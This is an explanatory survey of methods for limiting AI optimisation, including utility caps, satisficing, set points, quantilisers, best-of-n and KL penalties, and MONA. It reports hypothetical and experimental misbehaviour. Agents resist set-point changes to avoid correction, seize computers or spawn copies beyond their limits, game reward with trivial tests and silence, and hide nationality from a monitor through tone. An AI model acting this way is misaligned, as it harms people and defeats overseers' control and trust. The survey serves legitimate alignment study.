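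Rohin Shah accepts the theorems but argues that they don't imply goal-directed behaviour. Even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to a history with exactly those twitches and 0 to all others. Katja Grace, in a post listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments*, answers that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent with conflicting goals can see that it is wasting resources, which gives it a reason to make its goals consistent.

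Shah's point seems to refute any attempt to derive the first premise from the theorems alone, since the theorems don't show that an agent will push anything in the outside world to an extreme. But the theorems don't make this outcome unlikely either. Companies could still build maximisers to get better results, or train agents that behave like maximisers in some situations.

### Problems with exact answers

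Some problems have an exact check, so searching harder can't produce a wrong answer that passes. If someone asks for the two prime factors of a 300-digit number, a program can multiply the proposed factors and test that both are prime. Checkmate in chess can also be checked exactly. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) makes a similar point about ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an exact check of the environment determines the reward, so an agent has no fallible judge to exploit. A ban on all maximisation would rule out many harmless and useful searches of this kind.

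An exact check can still leave out something people care about. If a programmer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. The check also covers only the answer, not how the agent finds it. A factoring program that can do nothing but arithmetic on one computer is harmless however hard it searches, but an agent with internet access might find the factors sooner by taking over other people's computers. The factors would be correct, and the score would not penalise the theft.

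## Bounded goals, satisficing and set points

An AI that has to factor one number can finish its job, yet it might still take over other people's computers to finish sooner. Its goal has a limit, but its methods don't. People who call an AI "bounded" may mean any of three limits, and an AI can have one without the others. Suppose an AI controls a broom and has to fill a cauldron with water:

- A bound on *utility* limits how much any outcome can count. A full cauldron scores 1, an empty one scores 0, and nothing scores more than 1.
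- A bound on the *task* limits the space, time and knowledge it involves. The AI has to have this cauldron full at six o'clock, using the well in the yard, and what happens later doesn't matter to it.
- A bound on *effort* limits what the AI spends. It may carry at most 30 buckets and plan for at most five minutes.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Suppose an AI manages a charity's money, and its utility is the number of lives it saves, with no upper limit. It can spend its last £5,000 on a treatment that will certainly save one life. A stranger asks for the money instead, and promises to save $10^{15}$ lives by magic. The AI thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, so the expected number of lives saved by paying him is

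$$10^{-12} \times 10^{15} = 1{,}000$$

and the AI gives him the money. If it were more sceptical, he could promise more lives, since adding zeros costs him nothing. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is a good reason to believe in God. The AI doesn't need to meet a stranger to have this problem, because it can think of improbable ways to save enormous numbers of lives by itself.

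A cap on utility solves this problem. If the AI counts at most 10,000 lives, the stranger's offer is worth no more than $10^{-12} \times 10^4 = 10^{-8}$ lives, and the AI pays for the treatment. More generally, if all utilities lie between 0 and 1, an outcome with probability $p$ can add at most $p$ to the expected utility of any action.

The cap has to be low enough to affect the AI's choices. A cap of $10^{15}$ lives would have made no difference here, which is why Yudkowsky, in his list of principles, calls for a scale on which ordinary results cover most of the range from 0 to 1. But a low cap makes the AI indifferent to real benefits above it, such as saving a million lives instead of 10,000.

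Making each extra life count for less than the one before isn't enough. If the utility of saving $n$ lives is $\log_{10}(1+n)$, the certain treatment has a utility of about 0.3. The stranger can beat it by promising to save $10^{10^{12}}$ lives, because even with a probability of $10^{-12}$, that promise has an expected utility of $10^{-12} \times 10^{12} = 1$.

### A full cauldron is never certainly full

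With utilities of 1 and 0, the broom's AI maximises the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose that probability is 0.999 once the AI has filled it, and that a leak sensor would raise it to 0.9999. The sensor is worth

$$0.9999 - 0.999 = 0.0009$$

This gain is very small, but the AI will install the sensor if nothing else it could do is worth more. Another device that cuts the remaining risk tenfold would add 0.00009, and so on. All possible improvements together add at most 0.001, but the AI never reaches certainty, so it always has a reason to continue. It might lock people out of the room in case they knock the cauldron over. The cap stops tiny probabilities from outweighing ordinary concerns, but once those concerns are settled, the AI still acts on the tiny probabilities.

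Setting an exact target doesn't help either. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a version of his 32-paperclip example with a target of exactly one million. The AI stops production there because making another paperclip would count as failure, but it keeps checking its count and builds more computers to check its reasoning.

A penalty for effort would give the broom's AI a stopping point. If installing each device subtracts 0.0005 from utility, the AI installs the first, which adds 0.0009, but not the second, which adds 0.00009. A deadline of six o'clock removes any reason to guard the cauldron overnight, though the AI can still do a lot of damage before six.

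Designers can also limit the certainty an AI aims for. In his list, Yudkowsky suggests treating a 99.9 per cent chance of a full cauldron as just as good as 99.99 per cent, and ignoring specific possibilities with a probability below about one in a million. If such a possibility still seems important, the AI should stop and raise an error. Suppose the paperclip AI is unsure of its total, and each independent count has a 1 per cent chance of missing a mistake. The chance that three counts all miss the same mistake is one in a million, so a fourth is pointless.

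The effect of this rule depends on how the AI divides up the possibilities. If a cauldron can leak in 10,000 different ways, each with a probability of one in ten million, an AI that ignores each of them separately will ignore a combined risk of one in a thousand. The rule is also wrong for some jobs, such as running a dam, where people want protection against very rare failures.

Limits on effort usually cover only what the AI does itself. An AI limited to 30 buckets and five minutes of work could persuade a crowd to carry 3,000. And if it still maximises, it will choose the most extreme plan those limits allow.

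Current language models don't always stop when a result is good enough. *SimulCost* (2026) tests them on choosing settings for physics simulations, where finer settings use more computing power. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases where a model had an accurate enough result early but kept looking for the optimal one, even though its instructions explained that every attempt added to the total computing power used. Some models chose much finer settings than they needed. Others stopped too soon and missed settings that would have worked with less computing power.

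### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term *satisficing* in 1956 to describe how organisms look for a good enough option because they seldom have the information or time to find the best one. In alignment research, a satisficer's threshold usually applies to expected utility. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent that values each paperclip at 1 and has a threshold of 9. Once the agent is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, which meets the threshold, so it has no reason to make more or to keep counting.

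An agent that accepts any option above a threshold of expected utility can still accept a reckless gamble. It would rank 20 paperclips for certain and a 90 per cent chance of a quadrillion equally. It could also accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of a quadrillion paperclips, which has an expected value of 1,000. A threshold on expected utility therefore doesn't replace a cap on utility.

Armstrong's main objection is that a satisficer has no reason not to turn itself into a maximiser:

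1. A satisficer looks for a plan whose expected utility reaches its threshold.
2. A maximiser with the same utility function and abilities would do at least as well from the same position, unless others punish it for being a maximiser.
3. So if the satisficer has any adequate plan, rewriting itself as a maximiser is also adequate.
4. If the rewriting is simple and the other plans are complicated, the satisficer may well choose to rewrite itself.

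This argument doesn't establish the title's claim that satisficers generally *want* to become maximisers, but a reader of Armstrong's post described a case where one would. Suppose the agent with a threshold of 9 enters a game show where a coin toss decides whether it gets 8 paperclips or an offer of 9. If it refuses the 9, it gets 10. The agent knows that it would accept the offer, so it expects only 8.5 paperclips on average, which is below its threshold. As a maximiser it would hold out for the 10 and expect 9 on average, so rewriting itself is its only adequate option. A satisficer that could commit itself in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but it would have to commit to refusing the offer, as a maximiser would.

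Other readers replied that maximising has drawbacks, such as time and trouble, which a satisficer could take into account. But if the utility function already includes these drawbacks, a maximiser takes them into account too, and the second step still holds. A house-hunter who stops because more viewings aren't worth the petrol is still maximising. To avoid Armstrong's conclusion, the agent would need an objection to maximising that isn't part of the utility it measures against its threshold.

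A better reply is that a threshold determines which plans are acceptable but not which of them the agent will choose. Armstrong seems to have reached a similar view, since LessWrong's page *Satisficer* lists a 2015 post of his called "Satisficers' undefined behaviour". The danger depends on how the agent searches for plans. If it considers simple, familiar plans first, an agent asked for ten paperclips will probably find them in a drawer long before it thinks of rewriting itself. For a job with no familiar solution, such as curing a disease, building a powerful maximiser might be one of the first adequate plans it finds. Even if only one in a thousand of the plans it chooses creates a maximiser, it will probably create one over 1,000 jobs.

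The threshold also has to stay where the designers put it, because a satisficer whose standards rise with its success can end up behaving like a maximiser. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler study an agent that repeatedly chooses among gambling machines without knowing their odds. It usually moves its threshold towards the best average payoff it has had so far, but occasionally raises it above that average. They prove that in the long run the agent chooses only the machines with the highest expected payoff.

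### Set points

A satisficer that needs nine paperclips has no objection to making a billion. A *set point*, which is a target level of a quantity where both too little and too much count as worse, gives an agent a reason to avoid the surplus. If there are several quantities $x_i$, each with a set point $x_i^*$ and a weight $w_i$, a simple reward is

$$R = -\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_i^*)^2$$

Suppose an AI controls a greenhouse with set points of 22 °C and 60 per cent humidity, each with a weight of 1. If the temperature is 26 °C and the humidity is 61 per cent, the reward is $-(16+1) = -17$. Cooling the greenhouse by one degree gains 7 points, and correcting the humidity gains only 1, so the AI works on the temperature first. As each quantity approaches its set point, the benefit of correcting it further shrinks towards zero.

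In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas recommends building AI systems with many goals that have set points. The idea comes from homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps quantities such as its temperature within a healthy range. Pihlakas points out that too much of something can harm the goal it was supposed to serve, as overeating harms health. Goals also can't always substitute for one another, since eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. An agent that has reached all its set points can rest. Pihlakas would apply the same principle to safety goals, because an AI that cared too much about being safe might use enormous resources to check that it had never harmed anyone.

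For goals with no natural set point, such as earning money, Pihlakas suggests diminishing returns. Suppose an agent can divide ten units between two goals, and its utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two amounts. Giving five units to each goal yields a utility of 3.2, while giving nine to one and one to the other yields 2.2. If utility were the sum of the units, both choices would yield 10. Diminishing returns lead the agent to balance the goals, but more of either still increases its utility.

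A set point limits the quantity, but it doesn't limit the agent's desire to control it. If $x$ is uncertain, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-x^*)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[x]-x^*\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x)$$

Even when the greenhouse averages 22 °C, the AI can therefore gain by making the temperature steadier. If the standard deviation is 2 degrees, the expected penalty is 4, and reducing the deviation to half a degree cuts it to 0.25. To steady the temperature further, a very capable AI might try to control the local electricity supply or the weather. A tolerance band, in which small deviations carry no penalty, removes most of this incentive. But if large deviations remain possible, the AI still gains slightly by making them less likely, just as the AI with the cauldron gains by making leaks less likely.

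Pihlakas also expects such agents to accept correction, because designers can build them to assume that their set points may change. The formula alone doesn't make them accept it. If the owner plans to raise the greenhouse's set point to 25 °C, the AI can predict that the temperature will deviate from the present set point by 3 degrees, with a penalty of 9, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Pihlakas acknowledges that the details of getting agents to accept new targets still need work.

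One of his readers raised a version of Armstrong's problem in which an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but is lazy, so every thought and action is slightly unpleasant for it. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin, but it could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness, and the copy would build the fortress. The reader added that giving the AI other goals wouldn't help, because it could pursue those while the copy worked.

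Pihlakas replied that set points are necessary for safety but not sufficient. He denied that the copy would have no downside for the AI, since the AI would be responsible for any harm the copy did to its other goals. This argument holds only if those goals cover everything the copy might damage. He also said that someone who orders 100 paperclips probably wants to take them away, so the AI doesn't need to keep them in the bin forever. This may be his best answer, but it depends on the task having an end, which a set point doesn't provide.

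### Can language models keep a quantity steady?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can follow goals like these. Each test ran ten times on each of two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the current numbers and the full history, then replied with how much to consume or harvest.

In the simplest test, two models each had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. A model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed. At every step where the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points per unit of deviation. Both models mostly succeeded.

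Both had trouble when there were two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for about 40 steps, then let the second climb. It was 232 above its target by step 96 and still 227 above at the end. In another run, the model began consuming 15, 20, 25 and then 30 units of the second resource, and kept increasing the amount with few interruptions. By the end, that quantity was 10,978 above its target. The penalty was then about 110,000 points per step, while the 325 units the model had consumed one step earlier earned it only 325 points.

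Another test had no set points. The model divided up to ten units per step between two totals, which started at 110 and 120, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon put everything into the first total and finished with 1,076 and 154. Ignoring the penalty, this earned about 254 points, compared with about 337 for an even division. Adding a sentence that recommended balance helped, but GPT-4o mini still finished one such run with 125 and 1,105.

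In a third test, the models harvested a crop that grew back faster when they left more of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much. GPT-4o mini let the crop reach its maximum and then took too little, often repeating a cycle such as 2, 3, 4.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the failures to those of a runaway optimiser. They suggest that the models may default to maximisation when uncertain, or may be continuing the pattern of their recent answers. The second explanation seems more likely for the most dramatic run. A model maximising its points would have stopped consuming, whereas 15, 20, 25, 30 is an easy sequence to continue. The harmless cycle of 2, 3, 4 could have the same cause. Continuing a pattern is still dangerous when a model controls something real, but adding set points to its goals wouldn't fix it, because the models already had set points and didn't keep to them.

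It is hard to know how common these failures are. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) reports that a model usually didn't recover once it had started to fail. The paper gives no overall failure rate, because failures began at different steps and affected different goals, and the researchers preferred individual runs to averages. They also told the models to "optimise for the best rewards" and gave them points for consumption, which may have encouraged some of the excess. Both models are now old, and much more capable ones might not make these mistakes.

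### Aiming for a range of outcomes

Instead of relying on a trained model to respect a target, designers could write a planning procedure that never maximises the quantity in its goal. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe such an agent. The group includes Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, whose project studies agents of this kind. The user gives the agent an *aspiration*, which is a range of acceptable values for the expected total of some quantity. The range can cover several quantities at once, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most a euro each. With one quantity, the agent works roughly like this:

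1. It calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that it could reach from each situation and after each action.
2. It picks a candidate action by any method its designers like. It then shifts the target range, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what that action can achieve.
3. If the candidate would take the expected total outside the target range, the agent pairs it with an action that errs in the other direction. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that bring the average back into the range.
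4. After acting, it sees what happened and sets a new target for the rest of the plan. The targets for the different possible results must average out to something within the previous range.

Suppose a shopping robot has to bring home between 2.5 and 3.5 apples on average. It takes a bus that has an even chance of reaching the market before it closes. The market sells apples in bags of three, and the robot can carry up to three bags but must buy at least one. After getting on the bus, it can expect between 1.5 and 4.5 apples, depending on how many it plans to buy. Its target is in the middle of this range, so if it arrives in time, it sets a new target of 5.5 to 6.5 apples, in the middle of what it can buy there. If the market is closed, its new target is zero. The two new targets average to between 2.75 and 3.25 apples, which is within the original target.

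If the robot's candidate action at the market is to buy two bags, it buys them, because six apples are within its new target. If the candidate is three bags, it could choose randomly between buying three bags and buying one, with a probability of at most 0.58 of buying three. This keeps the average at or below 6.5 apples.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets its target whenever the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. Many plans usually meet the target, so designers can use other criteria to choose among them. For example, the agent could stay close to what people normally do, or avoid situations where a malfunction could make the future very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against optimising these safety criteria as far as possible, since that would be another kind of maximisation. They suggest adding some randomness, arguing that a random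 adequate action is unlikely to be unusually harmful. Quantilisers, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, use a similar idea.

The guarantee covers only the average. If the robot in the example buys two bags whenever it reaches the market, it comes home with either six apples or none, both outside its target range. An agent asked to return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature could likewise get the right average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest preferring plans whose results vary little.

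An upper limit partly answers Armstrong's argument. The robot has a reason not to turn itself into an apple maximiser, which would bring home too many apples, but it has no reason not to become a machine that maximises the probability of meeting the target. An upper limit on that probability would have strange effects. If the broom's AI had to keep the probability of a full cauldron between 0.99 and 0.995, it wouldn't buy extra sensors, but it might have to risk a spill deliberately when the probability rose above 0.995. A range from 0.99 to 1 removes the need for deliberate spills and lets the AI stop at 0.99, though it doesn't forbid going further.

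The method has so far been worked out mainly for small, fully known worlds where the agent can list every situation. Early experiments suggest that an agent could learn the ranges it needs when there is only one quantity. Even then, part of the system has to find the plans that push that quantity as high and as low as possible before the agent can aim for something in between. If the target is close to the highest value the agent can reach, as it might be for a very difficult job, its plan has to be nearly the same as a maximiser's.

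## Limiting how hard an agent searches

Other researchers leave an agent's goal unchanged but limit its search for ways to achieve it. For example, the agent might choose only among actions that people would plausibly take, or plan only one step ahead.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed the best-known limit while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes her example of an AI that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Her alternative to a maximiser is the *quantiliser*, which works like this:

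1. Start with a *base distribution* $D$, which gives each action a probability. Here $D(a)$ could be the probability that a human trader would make trade $a$.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility, which here means profit.
3. Keep the best-scoring actions that together have a probability of $q$ under $D$, and discard the rest.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its probability under $D$.

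With $q = 0.1$, the AI picks a trade at random from the most profitable 10 per cent of those human traders make. With $q = 1$ it imitates them, and as $q$ approaches zero it gets closer to always choosing the most profitable trade that a person might make.

The remaining actions have a total probability of $q$, so step 4 multiplies their probabilities by $1/q$ to bring the total to 1. The quantiliser's probability $Q(a)$ of picking any action is therefore at most $D(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

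$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

Suppose one human trade in a million would crash the market. Even if all the disastrous trades are in the most profitable 1 per cent, they make up only one in ten thousand of the trades there. An AI with $q = 0.01$, which picks at random from that 1 per cent, therefore has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a crash, even if its designers don't know which trades are dangerous. A maximiser would make the most profitable trade every time, even if that trade crashed the market.

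No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility than a quantiliser. A method that picked some action with a probability above $D(a)/q$ would break the guarantee if that action were the only harmful one. To keep the guarantee, a method can at most give the best actions a probability of $D(a)/q$ each, which is what a quantiliser does.

The proof assumes that the effects missing from the utility function can only be harmful. Suppose half of all trades have a hidden cost of 100 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 100. Human traders break even on these hidden effects, but a quantiliser with $q = 0.5$ might make only the trades with hidden costs and lose an average of 100 per trade from them. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has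 a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. A reinforcement learning agent leaned forwards and fell over. Quantilisers based on recordings of human play did better than reinforcement learning on the true objective in all three tasks. However, they did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping task with $q = 0.01$, and somewhat worse in the other two. Copying people therefore usually avoided the failures of maximising just as well as quantilising did.

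### Where the guarantee weakens

The guarantee gets much weaker if the agent quantilises each step separately. Suppose an AI names two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns more for higher numbers, while the base distribution picks evenly across the range. With $q = 1/8$ for each choice, both numbers will be above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair only once in 64 tries, so if those pairs are the harmful ones, the AI is 64 times as dangerous. Over $T$ independent steps, the factor is

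$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}$$

With $q = 0.01$, three steps can turn a one-in-a-million disaster into a certainty. If the agent instead picks a whole pair from the best eighth of pairs, the factor stays at 8. But an agent that has to react to events can't easily pick whole plans in advance.

The factor for total harm also stays at $1/q$ if the harms from independent steps add up, as with small trading losses. This isn't always a safe assumption. Suppose an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records each choice as a 1 or a 0 and runs the record as a program after a million minutes. If the base distribution is a coin toss, a quantiliser with $q = 0.5$ can at most double the probability of each choice, but that is enough to write any program, including a dangerous one that a million coin tosses would almost certainly not produce.

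The base distribution also has to be safe. If one human trade in 50 were disastrous, the bound for $q = 0.01$ would be 200 per cent, which is no protection. Demski and Garrabrant compare a good base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe even though nobody has checked every apple. They also ask where such trusted distributions would come from.

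A quantiliser is unlikely to take actions that are very rare in its base distribution. If one trader in a billion would think of a brilliant strategy, a quantiliser based on those traders with $q = 0.01$ will use it at most once in ten million tries. Lowering $q$ makes the strategy more likely but weakens the protection by the same factor. Nobody has a general rule for choosing $q$, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when an agent could adjust its own threshold.

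Quantilising addresses Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser. MIRI points out that maximising can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilise. If people would hand a job to a maximiser once in a million times, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ does so at most once in ten thousand. But over 1,000 jobs, the probability that it does so at least once could reach about 10 per cent.

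### Sampling several answers

One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem. When $q$ isn't too small, a designer can approximate one without special training. For example, a language model can write 1,000 answers, a program can rank them, and the system can return one of the top ten at random.

A more common method, *best-of-n*, returns the single highest-scoring answer out of $n$. It has a similar guarantee. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one sampled answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, show that if no two answers have the same score, the method returns $y$ with probability

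$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n \;\le\; n\,\pi(y)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the model's ordinary probability of writing $y$. The inequality holds because the method can return $y$ only if at least one of the $n$ samples is $y$. With $n = 100$, a one-in-a-million disaster again has a probability of at most one in ten thousand. But if the model gives a bad answer 2 per cent of the time, the bound for $n = 100$ is useless.

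A small $n$ already brings most of the benefit. Beirami and colleagues prove that the chosen answer beats an ordinary one at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, judged by the same score that chose it. This limit is 80 per cent for $n = 4$ and 99 per cent for $n = 100$, while the possible increase in risk goes from 4 times to 100 times. They also prove that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model is at most

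$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 3.6 nats for $n = 100$ (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Researchers had treated this formula as exact, but it can be far too high. If a model has only two equally likely answers, choosing between them can never move it by more than 0.69 nats. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), best-of-n wins almost as often as any method could at the same divergence.

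Recent experiments support keeping $n$ moderate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that true quality sometimes rose with $n$ and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had found in 2022. A tuning procedure found the best $n$, but it requires some trustworthy measurements of true quality.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes correcting the scores instead, by subtracting a penalty that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, whose scores are less reliable. This is roughly a novelty bonus with the sign reversed. Its tests cover mathematics and reasoning problems, where answers are easy to check, so it isn't clear how well the penalty would work for more open-ended tasks.

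### Staying close to a base model

Companies have commonly limited reinforcement learning in a different way. They start with a base model that imitates human text, and train a new policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

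If rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, no response becomes more than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. Without a cap on the reward, there is no such limit, because a large enough scoring error can outweigh any penalty.

The KL divergence is an average, so a policy can stay close to the base model overall and still differ from it greatly in rare cases. Suppose the base model does something disastrous one time in a million, and training raises this to one time in a hundred while changing nothing else. The divergence is only about 0.08 nats, far below the 3.6 nats that best-of-100 sampling can reach. But the disaster is now 10,000 times as likely, whereas a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ could have made it at most 100 times as likely.

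Still, a KL penalty prevents any action to which the base model gives zero probability, because such an action would make the penalty infinite. A limit on how much probability training may move would be weaker. With a limit of 1 per cent, one in a hundred of the agent's actions could be something the base model never does.

### Imperfect imitators

People usually want an agent to stay close to some trusted person, but the penalty compares the agent with a model that imitates the person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference could be disastrous with a very capable agent. If the person would never take an action but the imitator, being uncertain, gives it a small probability, the agent can take it without incurring an infinite penalty.

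Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and prefers simple ones. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the person behaves, and any event $E$ that has never happened.
2. Construct a second hypothesis, on which the person behaves the same way until $E$ happens and then does whatever earns nearly the most reward.
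3. All the evidence so far fits both hypotheses equally well, so the imitator can prefer the first only because it is simpler.
4. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator still gives it about a millionth ($2^{-20}$) of the first one's probability.
5. So once $E$ happens, the agent can switch to the high-reward behaviour for a one-off cost of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues afterwards.

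The trusted person's real behaviour does not affect this divergence. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and the complexity of the simplest such event grows extremely slowly. Designers could forbid the switch by keeping total divergence over the agent's lifetime below 14 nats, but this would also leave little room for useful changes.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, using the 2023 language model Mixtral as both the student and the base model. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive, and it had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. It learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent also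 switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation.

The agents used most of their budget on the first few silences, and staying silent afterwards used little more. A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000 under the base model, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. GPT-3.5 chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent.

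This is some evidence that a predictor can assign too high a probability to simple, inhuman behaviour. It doesn't confirm the theorem, because the models were far from ideal reasoners and silence wasn't a sophisticated plan for gaining reward. It also suggests that designers should limit the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token, since a long conversation gives an agent more time to benefit from one early switch.

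Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. For each action, it uses the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently credible hypothesis about the person. If the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true description of the person is among the credible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so an agent that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the person. However, nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and it might ask for help too often to be useful.

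### Comparing the states an agent visits

A policy can also stay close to the base policy at every step and still lead to very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of an AI that controls a diabetic patient's insulin and whose proxy reward puts too much weight on saving money. If it gives slightly less insulin each time, every dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose level moves far outside the healthy range.

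They therefore compare *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure $\mu$ records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. They also replace the KL divergence with the $\chi^2$ divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is much more sensitive than the KL divergence to increases in the probability of rare disasters. If a disaster's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is 0.08 nats, but the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 100.

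Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a new policy improves the proxy by 2. If the policy's $\chi^2$ divergence from the base policy is 4, the true reward must rise by at least 1. If the divergence is 25, the lower bound is −1.25, so the true reward could fall. Designers can use the formula to check whether an improvement is real, provided they can estimate the correlation and the divergence.

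Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on flawed proxies in several simulations and then measured the true reward. A higher number is better in each row of this table, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
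| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In the traffic task, the agent without a penalty increased the average speed by making self-driving cars block the slip roads, which left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely. Penalties on occupancy prevented such failures and usually led to more improvement than penalties on actions.

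The comparison uses the best penalty strength for each method, but a designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have to guess it. The method also needs a second network to estimate the divergence.

For a chatbot that answers one prompt, comparing occupancy is the same as comparing responses, so only the choice of divergence matters. In that setting, the true score rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with the $\chi^2$ penalty and to 16.81 with the KL penalty. The benefit should be larger for language-model agents that take many actions, because small changes to each action can add up.

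### Planning only a short way ahead

Reinforcement learning normally strengthens an action if it leads to reward later, so an agent can learn to prepare a trick several steps in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training gives each action $a_i$ credit only for

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. In particular, training rewards it for gathering information only when the overseer can see why the information would help.

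In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, so a trivial program could pass them. If the problem was to recognise isosceles triangles, for example, it could test only isosceles triangles and write a program that always returned true. Over ten training runs with each method, the MONA agents earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests.

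A second experiment involved loan applications. The model had to rewrite an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The monitor rarely detected this, but changing only the nationality greatly reduced the agent's score. The same change made no difference to the MONA agent, which scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

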